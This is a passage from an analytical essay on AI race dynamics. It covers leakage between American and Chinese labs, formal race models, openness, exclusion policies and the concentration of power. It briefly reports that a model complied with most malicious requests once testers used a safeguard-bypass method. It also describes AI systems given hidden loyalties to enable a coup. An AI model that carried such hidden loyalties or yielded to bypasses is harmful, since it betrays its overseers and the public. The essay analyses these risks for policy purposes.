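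The lag between Chinese and American labs gives a rough upper limit on leakage. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. A Chinese lab that relied on its own work and was no more efficient would then make only 53 percent of the leader's progress each month. If it has stayed the same distance behind, the other 47 percent must have come from leakage or from better use of its chips. Under Gan's rule that four times the chips double the pace, a tenfold disadvantage would raise that share to 68 percent. Chinese labs have clearly become more efficient through their own work, so the share from leakage is probably well below these limits.

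### Following without theft

A fast follower reaches a known capability soon after the leader and at lower cost, and it may not need any secret information. Fast followers existed long before the accusations of 2026. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power used for o1, though the figure for o1 is largely a guess.

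Lawful copying is also hard to separate from unlawful copying. Fedasiuk explains that every lab uses distillation, and any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He therefore proposes punishing large-scale fraud and keeping distillation legal. Even if fraud and espionage stopped completely, followers could still learn from published research, open weights, employees who change jobs, and the example of each new product.

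Followers can also earn enough to keep competing. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that some Chinese models handle about 75 percent of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American ones. Goldstein and Salib rely on this kind of competition in arguing that AI is not a natural monopoly.

There is good evidence that labs will still be able to enter the race as followers without theft, but weaker evidence that they will be able to enter as contenders. Reproducing AlphaFold 2 did not put the academic team ahead of Google DeepMind. Epoch AI thinks a lab's own innovations are the only route to greater efficiency that could take it past the leaders, and doubts that labs with a tenth as many chips will innovate faster than the leaders. A fast follower can still count as a contender if it is close enough to change what the leaders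 do, as several Chinese labs now seem to be. To have a real chance of winning, it would need more chips or a breakthrough of its own.

### If the leaders slowed down

A six-month lag is not enough to predict what would happen if the leaders slowed down to work on safety. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate homegrown capability, which comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, from capability that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in research. During an American slowdown, homegrown progress would continue, but there would be less and less left to copy.

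Suppose a follower has stayed six months behind, and the leaders then halve their speed. The follower gains progress from leakage in proportion to the lead, because a larger lead leaves more to copy. The table gives the lead in months of progress at the leaders' old speed.

| Homegrown share of the follower's progress | Lead after 6 months | Lead after 12 months | Lead after 12 months if leakage stops |
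|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| 0% | 4.1 | 3.4 | 12.0 |

A fully independent follower catches up within a year. A follower that gets half its progress from leakage is still behind after a year. If the leaks stop, it doesn't gain on the leaders. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and is relatively easy to reduce.

Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down because its main advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. A leading American lab with 3.5 times its rival's computing power could match that rival's research effort using about 29 percent of its computing power, and use much of the rest for safety and security. This assumes that export controls hold. Epoch AI thinks the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much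 within two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run, when China may make more of its own chips.

A single theft could still undo the leaders' plan to slow down. If they were moving at full speed, a thief that caught up with them but could progress only half as fast would fall behind again. If they had slowed to half speed, the thief would stay level with them and remain a contender, even if the theft had not made it any faster.

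## How leakage changes the risks that leaders take

Leakage changes how careful the leading labs are in three ways. It brings in more teams by making entry cheaper, it shrinks the leader's lead, and it makes winning worth less if rivals can soon copy the result. In most of the race models, leaders are less careful when there are more teams or their lead is smaller, and more careful when winning is worth less.

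### More teams

In the market example, firms enter until (n + 1)² = A²/F. If leakage cuts the fixed cost F to a quarter, n + 1 doubles, so fifteen firms enter instead of seven. The best number for the market rises too, but only from three to five. Cheaper entry also draws more labs into contests for AGI. A Tullock contest with a prize of 100 attracts five labs when entry costs 4 and ten when it costs 1.

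The firms that entered before the leak lose money. Each of the original seven paid a fixed cost of 1, which it could just recover with seven firms in the market. With fifteen firms, each earns only 0.25, which covers a newcomer's fixed cost but not an original firm's. Fewer of the original firms would have paid the full cost if they had expected the leak.

Most newcomers will be users or distant followers, which don't increase n. If all eight new firms were contenders as capable on average as the existing ones, the risk in the public-information version of the Armstrong model would rise from 87.5 to 93.8 percent (at μ = e = 1). The risk would not change if none of them came close to the leader.

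Shared knowledge also improves small teams' odds of winning. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) argues that if each team has to make every discovery itself, its chance of winning grows more than in proportion to its size. If all teams draw on the same ideas and the winner only adds the last one, the chance grows roughly in proportion to size. In a Tullock contest, this is like a fall in decisiveness, α. A team a tenth the size of its only rival wins about 1 percent of the time at α = 2 and 9 percent at α = 1. The argument works only if the last thing needed to win is an idea. If it is computing power, sharing ideas favours whoever has the most chips.

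### A smaller lead

In the public-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader sets its safety level at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is enmity. The model does not include leaks, but it can be extended to include them by assuming that a share λ of the lead passes to the second team before the teams choose their precautions.

1. The lead falls to (1 − λ)Δ, so the leader's safety level falls to (1 − λ)Δ/e.
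2. With n teams, the lead before the leak averages μ/(n + 1).
3. If μ = e = 1, the average safety level is therefore (1 − λ)/(n + 1), and the chance of disaster is

1 − (1 − λ)/(n + 1).

| Teams | Nothing leaks | A quarter of the lead leaks | Half leaks | Three quarters leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 83.3% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 81.3% | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| 7 | 87.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% | 96.9% |

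Leaking half the lead in a three-team race raises the risk as much as increasing the number of teams to seven. When skill matters more, at μ = 3, the leak raises the risk nearly as much, from 39.8 to 63.0 percent, compared with 64.0 percent for seven teams without a leak.

The risk also depends on who receives the leak. If every rival closes half its gap to the leader, the second team is still second, so the risk is the same as if only the second team had benefited. Publishing a method is then no worse than losing it to the closest rival, provided no new contender joins. If only the third team closes half its gap, it overtakes the second team half the time, and the risk with three teams rises to 81.3 percent instead of 87.5 percent.

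In this model, capability means the ability to reach the prize, which takes more than having a good AI system today. A thief that copies the leader's weights but has few chips closes only part of the capability gap, so λ is less than 1.

The extension also keeps the assumption that the highest score always wins. If luck is added, as in the formula of Emery-Xu and colleagues, halving a lead of 0.2 cuts the leader's chance of winning from 98 to 88 percent when luck matters little (m = 20), but only from 55 to 52.5 percent when it matters a great deal (m = 1). A partial leak should therefore change the leader's behaviour much less when luck matters a great deal.

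### Leaks of news

News of a lab's progress can leak without the capability itself leaking. According to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of the Emery-Xu paper, teams that learn they are close together compete harder and cut corners, while teams that learn they are far apart compete less.

News of each other's progress can also help rivals restrain each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that knowledge. Two firms can agree to advance at speed g. If each sees the other's progress only after a delay L, one of them can go at full speed and build a lead of L × (1 − g) before the other reacts. If g is one half and the delay is six months, the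 lead equals three months of full-speed work. The rival can then match the cheater's speed but not exceed it, so the lead lasts. A longer delay therefore makes cheating more tempting and mutual restraint harder to sustain.

A leak that reveals hidden work therefore makes a slowdown easier to maintain. A leak of the capability might also help here, because a rival could then copy what the cheater had built, and the cheater would not have a lasting lead.

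### A smaller prize

Suppose the winner earns $10 billion a year more than its rivals until they catch up. It gains $30 billion if they take three years and $5 billion if they take six months. A lab that expects rivals to copy its system quickly has less reason to hurry.

In Gan's calibration, the three labs put half of their computing power into capability research, and the risk is 75 percent. If the prize is a third as large, that share falls to 8.4 percent and the risk to 48.7 percent. If the prize is three times as large, the labs put everything except their fixed safety budgets into capability research, and the risk rises to 81.4 percent.

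In the Armstrong model, enmity is what a team stands to gain by winning instead of letting a rival win safely. Leakage doesn't change the leader's precautions if it reduces enmity and the lead by the same proportion. For example, if half the lead leaks in a three-team race with μ = 1 and an initial enmity of 1, the leader takes the same precautions as before if enmity falls to 0.5.

| Fall in the stake | Chance of disaster |
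|---|---|
| None | 87.5% |
| A quarter | 83.3% |
| Half | 75.0% |
| Three quarters | 53.1% |

Without leakage the risk was 75 percent, so a large enough fall in the stake makes the race safer than it was before the leak. If the leak also brought in a fourth team, the stake would have to fall by 60 percent to keep the risk at 75 percent.

The timing of leaks determines which effect is stronger. Leaks during the race shrink the lead, but the prize shrinks only if labs expect rivals to copy the final result. A lab values winning just as much if it expects to stop all leaks by the time it builds AGI, or to use AGI at once to keep rivals from catching up. Leaks are therefore more likely to shrink the prize if it is profit from selling AI than if it is a lasting military advantage.

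A smaller prize also discourages entry. When the entry cost in the Tullock example falls from 4 to 1, ten labs enter for a prize of 100, but only seven for a prize of 50.

### Openness as deliberate leakage

Developers also choose to share their work. Bostrom uses "openness" mainly to mean releasing code and publishing algorithms and ideas as soon as practical. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so he expects that more of them could build systems near the state of the art. A leader then loses two options.

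The first is pausing. Suppose the leader needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling its AI after the rest of the system works. If it is six months ahead, it can finish this work before anyone catches up. If half that lead has leaked, a rival catches up after three months. Bostrom expects at least one rival in a large enough group to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

A leader also needs to be well ahead to choose a system that is safe but weaker. If safety measures made an AI a hundred times slower, a lab with close rivals could not use them without falling behind. The lab might need them only until researchers found better methods, but in a close race it could lose its lead before then.

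Openness could still make labs more careful if it convinced them that the winner would share the benefits. Bostrom argues that developers who expect to benefit fully from AI even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety, and can cooperate more easily. But a promise to share must be hard to break. A lab could publish freely now, when its ideas would probably spread before the final stage anyway, and stop publishing later to protect its lead. This would keep the option of pausing development, but it would not commit the lab to sharing, because the lab could reverse the policy.

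Smaller prizes could also reduce investment in research. Bostrom considers this more likely if a rule makes every developer publish than if one lab chooses to. Even under such a rule, developers would have some reasons to invest. An inventor keeps a brief advantage because copying takes time, and may own something the idea makes more valuable, such as chips. Openness would also save labs from repeating each other's work. Bostrom concludes that such a rule could speed up or slow down progress, while one lab's decision to publish more would probably speed it up.

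Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, and safety research may not speed up as much as other research, because researchers already share much of it. But outsiders could help find flaws. Developers can deceive themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, which they can test more directly. Bostrom therefore considers sharing safety methods clearly good if it does not reveal too much else, but worries that sharing code and scientific ideas would make the race closer.

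### Publishing everything at once

Gan finds that complete openness would have the opposite effect. Suppose every lab publishes each capability finding immediately, so that all of them work from one shared frontier. If one lab does a little more research:

1. All the labs reach the finish earlier by the same amount, so its chance of winning the prize does not change.
2. The shared hazard rises for everyone, and the lab takes all of that increase into account, because it no longer has a separate frontier that accounts for only part of the industry's hazard.
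3. Its only gain is that its own payoff arrives sooner.

The lab therefore slows down whenever another month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard by more than the monthly discount rate. This hurdle is the same for any number of labs. The table compares it, for three labs, with the hurdle in a private race and in a race where labs keep their findings private but a lottery awards the prize.

| | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
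|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private findings, ordinary race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Private findings, prize by lottery | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Immediate publication of everything | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

This seems to contradict the Armstrong extension, where the leader takes no precautions once its whole lead has leaked. The results differ because a single leak in the extension makes the teams equal, and any of them can then get ahead by cutting safety. In Gan's case, sharing never stops, so a lab that hurries also moves its rivals forward and gains no advantage.

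Real publication falls short of this in several ways. A lab that delays publication keeps its head start until it publishes. In Gan's calibration, a lab that is six months ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 44 percent of the time instead of 33 percent, so delay restores part of the contest. Labs can also keep some research private to get ahead. Foreign rivals can read whatever domestic labs publish, an effect that Gan leaves out. The developers of today's open-weight models release finished systems, not every finding as they make it.

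Gan also assumes that equal access to findings gives every lab an equal chance of winning the prize. If Bostrom is right that computing power would then be the main difference between developers, they could keep racing by buying chips. New labs could add to the danger too. Gan measures the shared effort by the labs' average research share, so an extra lab does not speed up progress at the frontier. If the labs' research added up instead, each newcomer attracted by the free knowledge would bring AGI closer.

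### Number and closeness in experiments

Two experiments from 2026 give some evidence on whether closeness or the number of rivals matters more. Fernández Domingos and Han ran two-player races online, with people acting as companies. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. The company in front won 100 units, but its unsafe choices could cause a setback that wiped out all its earnings. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game, if every choice had been unsafe, and proportionally lower if only some had been.

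In the 2,888 analysed decisions by 338 people, the clearest pattern was that players responded to their opponent's last move. Among players who had just chosen safety themselves, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 84 percent higher if the opponent had been unsafe. That would raise a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe to about 65 percent.

The effect of position is less certain. After rounds in which both players had chosen safety, each step of lead (the progress from one safe round) was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out what each player did in the first round. Among players who had just been unsafe, a bigger lead was associated with slightly more unsafe play, possibly because they had got ahead by playing unsafely often.

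Even if position matters, a leak could make the leader less careful as its lead shrinks and the follower more careful as it catches up. The race would then be more dangerous overall only if the leader's choices mattered more than the follower's, as they do in the Armstrong model. Unlike in an AI race, a setback in the experiment harmed only the company that suffered it. A direct test of leakage would give randomly chosen followers part of the leader's progress.

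The evidence on group size comes from the AI agents in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Their unsafe play did not rise steadily as groups grew from three players to five. The comparison covers 180 races and 6,120 decisions, but the payoffs also changed with group size. If every player played safe, each earned a third of a unit per round in groups of three, earned nothing in groups of four, and lost a fifth of a unit in groups of five.

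GPT-5-nano played unsafe more often when it was last (33.1 percent of the time) than when it was leading or tied for the lead (19.7 percent). The difference was smaller for GPT-5.4-nano, at 86.5 and 83.6 percent. But when the prompt gave GPT-5-nano a strong taste for risk, the pattern reversed, and it played unsafe 63.2 percent of the time as a leader and 50.2 percent when last. The researchers suspect this is because companies that often play unsafe tend to become leaders.

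The wording of the prompt affected play far more than position or group size did. Changing the company's character from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised unsafe play by 50.5 percentage points for GPT-5-nano and 98.2 for GPT-5.4-nano. The agents may also have misunderstood the state of the race. When the researchers tested a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

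## The argument for keeping the race to a few actors

If each added contender makes a race more dangerous, keeping contenders out looks like a way to make it safer. That conclusion needs more than the race models, because the full argument has five premises:

1. Adding contenders raises the danger.
2. Governments or labs can hold the number of contenders down.
3. The contenders that remain are at least as careful as those kept out.
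4. The means of exclusion do not make the remaining rivals race harder.
5. The harm from concentrating AI in fewer hands is smaller than the safety gained.

Gan and Bueno de Mesquita et al. support premise 1, but Polborn's model contradicts it. Premises 2 to 4 concern what happens when someone tries to keep contenders out. Premise 5 is more about power than racing.

### What the proponents propose

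OpenAI made the most direct promise in its 2018 charter, committing to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later presented this clause as an alternative to racing in the last stage before AGI.

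Such a promise could make a race much safer. Suppose three labs in the Armstrong model have public capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and an enmity of 1. The leader sets its safety level at 0.1. If the second lab drops out, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, even before the second lab helps it. But the promise applies only if another project gets close before OpenAI does, so it may not cover a race in which the two are level. OpenAI also decides whether a competitor is careful enough.

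The promise may have lapsed, although the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, does not repeat it, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. Altman now opposes leaving power with a handful of companies, but expects periods when OpenAI must work with other AGI projects to solve safety problems before going further.

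In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a nonproliferation policy. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, developers would guard their models' weights, and technical safeguards would make the models harder to misuse. The policy is aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors, few of whom would be contenders in the race anyway. For rival superpowers, Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence. Each state would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks).

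Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for extending the American lead over China to 12 to 24 months by 2028. It argues that when Chinese labs are close behind, labs in both countries feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

### A longer lead is not a smaller field

Anthropic prefers a scenario in which a few labs, all American, share the frontier. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. A longer lead over China affects the race between companies only if a Chinese lab is the rival that the leading company worries about most.

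In the public-information version of the Armstrong model, removing a competitor might do little to make the leader more careful. Suppose the leader has an American rival 0.05 behind with an enmity of 0.3, and a Chinese rival 0.2 behind with an enmity of 1. The American rival limits the leader's safety level to 0.17, which is lower than the 0.2 limit the Chinese rival would impose. Doubling the lead over the Chinese lab, or removing that lab from the race, would therefore leave the leader's safety level at 0.17.

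The best reply is that one government can regulate all the American labs. A longer lead would remove the common objection that regulating them would let China catch up. The benefit then depends on whether the US government uses the extra time to regulate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that it would, because the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would share human goals.

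### Ways to hold the number down

Mergers, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend, need willing partners and the approval of competition authorities, and one between an American and a Chinese contender is hard to imagine. Their effect can also be reversed when employees leave to start a competitor. Google combined its two main AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023, but a group of OpenAI employees had left to found Anthropic in 2021.

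A government could also require a licence to train the most capable models, and issue only a few. The limit would apply only to developers that the government can regulate. If the United States had issued three licences in late 2026, the number of contenders would have fallen from nine to seven. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer to make developers legally liable for harm, which makes careless entry more expensive without limiting the number of developers.

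Such rules can protect incumbents more than the public. Fedasiuk warns that stopping distillation outright would shelter two or three frontier labs and hurt every other developer.

Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that chip export controls can limit how many developers abroad have enough chips to train a frontier model, which may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, but can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

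The chip export controls leak. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which is possible because the law covers chip sales but not remote access. The United States has also loosened the controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. Toner told Robert Wiblin in an interview that there has been very little agreement on what the controls are for.

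Strict controls on chips might reduce the number of Chinese contenders without putting China further behind. Gan's rule is that four times the chips double the pace, so cutting the supply of four equal Chinese labs to a quarter would halve the speed of each. If Beijing responded by putting all the remaining chips into one lab, that lab would move as fast as each of the four did before the cut. China would then have one contender instead of four, probably under closer state control.

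Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that security could stop a superpower from stealing model weights. Good security against weaker thieves still matters, because it limits how many teams can start from a stolen frontier model.

All these measures work better when there are few developers to begin with. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. One reason is that each developer is another possible source of leaks.

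### What a delay is worth

Exclusion works only for a limited time. Toner observes that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly. If that second cost fell by two thirds each year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget could match the leader's current model in a little over four years.

AGI is also a fixed level of performance, so controls on chips can limit how many developers might reach it first, but not how many reach it eventually. Rendall and colleagues make the same point about superintelligence. They expect better algorithms to make it achievable on widely available hardware in the long run. Developers who reach AGI later would matter less if the first AGI could protect the world against a dangerous successor.

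Leakage tends to shorten the time a contender is kept out, rather than prevent the exclusion altogether. If each contender has a 2 percent chance a year of causing a disaster, controls that keep one out for two years avoid about a 4 percent chance that it causes one in that time.

| | Race lasts 3 years | Race lasts 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from this contender without controls | 5.9% | 18.3% |
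| Risk with a two-year delay | 2.0% | 14.9% |

The delay lowers this contender's risk by a similar number of percentage points in both cases, but that is two thirds of its risk in the short race and less than a fifth in the long one. The case for exclusion is therefore stronger if AGI is near. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticizes Anthropic's paper on this point. It lists seven assumptions that it presents as unfounded, the first being that transformative AI will arrive within two years.

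Delaying rivals also gives the leader time for safety work. In July 2026, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). If Chinese labs kept up their pace, a six-month pause for safety work would leave the American labs 1.5 months ahead at the middle of the first range and nine months ahead at the middle of the second. But nobody can observe what the lead would have been without distillation.

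The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could "cash in" part of it to get safety right. A lead improves safety only if whoever holds it is willing to do this, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admits that it is hard. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Futurism's *In Excelsis AI*, he wrote that building AI carefully is "in genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead.

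For threats such as AI-assisted terrorism, a delay between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread is useful even if the leading labs never slow down. Toner calls this delay an adaptation buffer. During it, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do, and can help power companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI that escapes human control.

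### Whether the careful contenders remain

None of the ways to exclude competitors directly favors cautious labs. Chip controls select by country, high costs select by wealth, and mergers depend on which labs agree to merge. Whether this matters depends on how labs cause harm.

Suppose three careful labs each have a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster and three careless labs each have a 15 percent chance. If every lab's system is an independent danger, the total risk is 47 percent. Excluding the careless labs would cut it to 14 percent, and even excluding the careful ones would cut it to 39 percent. If only the winner's system matters and all six labs are equally likely to win, the risk is 10 percent. Excluding the careless labs would then cut it to 5 percent, but excluding the careful ones would raise it to 15 percent.

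Anthropic's evidence that Chinese labs are less careful comes mostly from tests of their models and from what the labs publish. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed testing whether its models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An American government centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

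These differences are large, but Anthropic chose the figures and competes with the labs they describe. The figures also measure protection against misuse by customers, which may be weak evidence of how a lab would behave when training a system that could escape its control. Some people inside the American labs also doubt that those labs are cautious. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry in September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

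The evidence therefore gives some support for keeping current Chinese models away from people who would misuse them, but much less for the claim that an American winner would be more careful in the final stage of the race.

### Whether exclusion makes rivals race harder

Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to start if Americans insist that a race is under way. Attempts to hold China back could send that message.

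China's response to Amodei in September 2026 shows the difficulty of seeking its cooperation while restricting its access to chips. In an essay on September 12, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down and asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips to China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States wanted technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering.

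Anthropic replies that controls did not cause China's push for its own chips, since Beijing had started its main industrial programmes years earlier. It also argues that Chinese efficiency gains have not made up for the shortage, because finding better algorithms also takes chips. Both points concern what China can build, not whether the controls make its leaders more determined to win or less willing to accept limits later. Angry statements from Beijing are weak evidence of either, since a government may denounce a policy without changing its plans.

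Anthropic expects safety talks to go best when the United States is far ahead. That is plausible if China would accept limits in exchange for something the United States could offer, such as chips, but less so if China thinks the United States intends to become unbeatable. Rendall and colleagues note that states have sometimes started wars to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They find it hard to imagine two nuclear powers deliberately going to war over AI now, but think it would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

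The deterrence plan of Hendrycks and colleagues has the same implication, because it assumes that states would sabotage a rival nearing a monopoly on superintelligence. A more effective lead gives others more reason to attack it. Security against theft would probably also keep out saboteurs, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if cyberattacks stopped working, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles.

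In the no-information version of the Armstrong model, only the product of enmity and the number of teams matters. Cutting nine teams to six therefore makes the race safer only if enmity rises by less than 50 percent. At μ = 3, nine teams with an enmity of 0.5 run a 33 percent risk. If excluding three of them raises the others' enmity to 0.8, the risk rises to 37.5 percent.

### Two hostile rivals or five wary ones

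Successful exclusion could leave one American and one Chinese project, which is probably the most hostile pair available. Suppose each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, so that e = 1. The alternative is five wary teams with an enmity of 0.3, who want to win but would much rather lose than risk a disaster. The Armstrong model gives these risks at μ = 1:

| | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
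|---|---|---|---|
| Two hostile teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five wary teams | 33% | 62% | 51% |
| Five hostile teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Five teams are safer than two hostile ones if enmity among the five is below about 0.4 in the first two columns and 0.5 in the third. The wary teams have a larger advantage under Polborn's formula, where their risk at α = 1 is 6 percent, compared with 33 percent for the hostile teams. The main version of Gan's model has no measure of enmity, but the prize has a similar role. In that model, five labs are as safe as two if the prize for the five is about a quarter as large.

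The one real advantage of having two rivals instead of five is that they can monitor each other more easily. There is one pair to monitor instead of ten, and a side that detects cheating knows who did it. If the two could reach an agreement, easier monitoring might outweigh their hostility. Without an agreement, in the models, five rivals are better than two, as long as all five stay wary.

### The nuclear debate between Waltz and Sagan

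Political scientists have had a similar argument about nuclear weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), Kenneth Waltz argued that a state with even a few weapons that could survive an attack can deter a much stronger enemy, because no gain is worth the loss of several cities. He expected new nuclear states to be cautious, as the earlier ones had been, and a gradual spread of the weapons to make war less likely.

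Scott Sagan replied that the organisations that control nuclear weapons make mistakes. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an American base in Duluth shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a faulty circuit turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. Sagan expected more such accidents as more states acquired nuclear weapons, and thought some military leaders would favour attacking a rival before its weapons were ready.

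Waltz's argument applies poorly to an AI race. A bomb does nothing until somebody decides to use it, so the threat of retaliation can prevent its use. Some of the worst AI disasters could start by accident during training or testing, and the threat of retaliation can't prevent those. Waltz also argues that a small arsenal is enough to keep a weaker state safe, but a lab or country six months behind in AI may have no comparable protection. His reasoning fits better if AI never gives anyone a decisive advantage.

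Sagan's argument applies better to AI, because every lab is an organisation that can have accidents. But Sagan was especially worried that new nuclear states would be poorer and less stable than the old ones, whereas a new AI lab may have experienced staff and be more careful than its rivals.

The history of nuclear nonproliferation suggests that the number of actors can be kept low. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, yet only nine have them today. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* recounts that this took an international inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Even so, nonproliferation was enforceable only because bombs depend on enriched uranium. Toner asks what would have happened if each year's advances had let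 people build a bomb with less of it. Inspectors would eventually have had to watch anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

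## The dangers of concentrating AI in a few hands

Even if governments could limit the race to a few careful labs, those labs, or the governments behind them, might become too powerful. A small group could seize control of a country. AI companies could overcharge customers or shut them out. A single failure could affect everyone, and outsiders could lose the ability to check what developers do. These harms depend on different counts of organisations, so a merger of two contenders could greatly increase one harm and leave another unchanged.

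### Seizing political power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI would remove an old obstacle to taking over a country. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who may refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a very small group might manage without them. Davidson and colleagues describe three routes:

- political or military leaders replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to them
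- the heads of an AI project build secret loyalties into systems that others, such as the armed forces, then use
- a few people gain exclusive access to AI that far surpasses everyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

The number of contenders matters most when the danger is one group having exclusive access to the best AI. If several labs are at about the same level, plotters in one of them face opponents with similar systems. Competing labs also have to sell their best models to keep up, and their experts might discover hidden loyalties in a rival's systems. The number matters less if the plotter is a head of government, because a government with five suppliers can order all five to build systems that obey its leader.

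Each lab is also one more group that might attempt a coup. Suppose the leaders of each lab have a 10 percent chance of trying, and each rival lab has a chance b of stopping them. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.1 × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ.

| Labs | Each rival stops half of attempts | Each rival stops a fifth of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 15.4% |
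| 3 | 7.3% | 18.0% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 18.9% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 14.1% |

When rivals are strong, going from three labs to two raises the risk of a coup by 2.5 percentage points. When they are weak, it lowers the risk by 2.6 points, because there are fewer groups that might attempt one. Extra labs therefore protect against coups only if they can resist one another, and labs far behind the leader may not be able to.

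### Prices, wages and access

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra studied the market for large AI models in a 2025 paper. Akimitsu, who considers the paper the most rigorous economic work on the subject, reports that they found a structural tendency towards concentration. Large developers can spread the cost of computing power, data and talent over more customers and uses.

This tendency doesn't have to end in a monopoly. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* points out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. But that assumes total revenue stays the same when a second seller enters, and price competition usually reduces it.

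Users lose more from the last merger than from earlier ones. In the market example where seven firms enter, going from three firms to two raises the margin between price and cost by a third, and users lose 3.8. Going from two to one raises the margin by half, and users lose 6.2.

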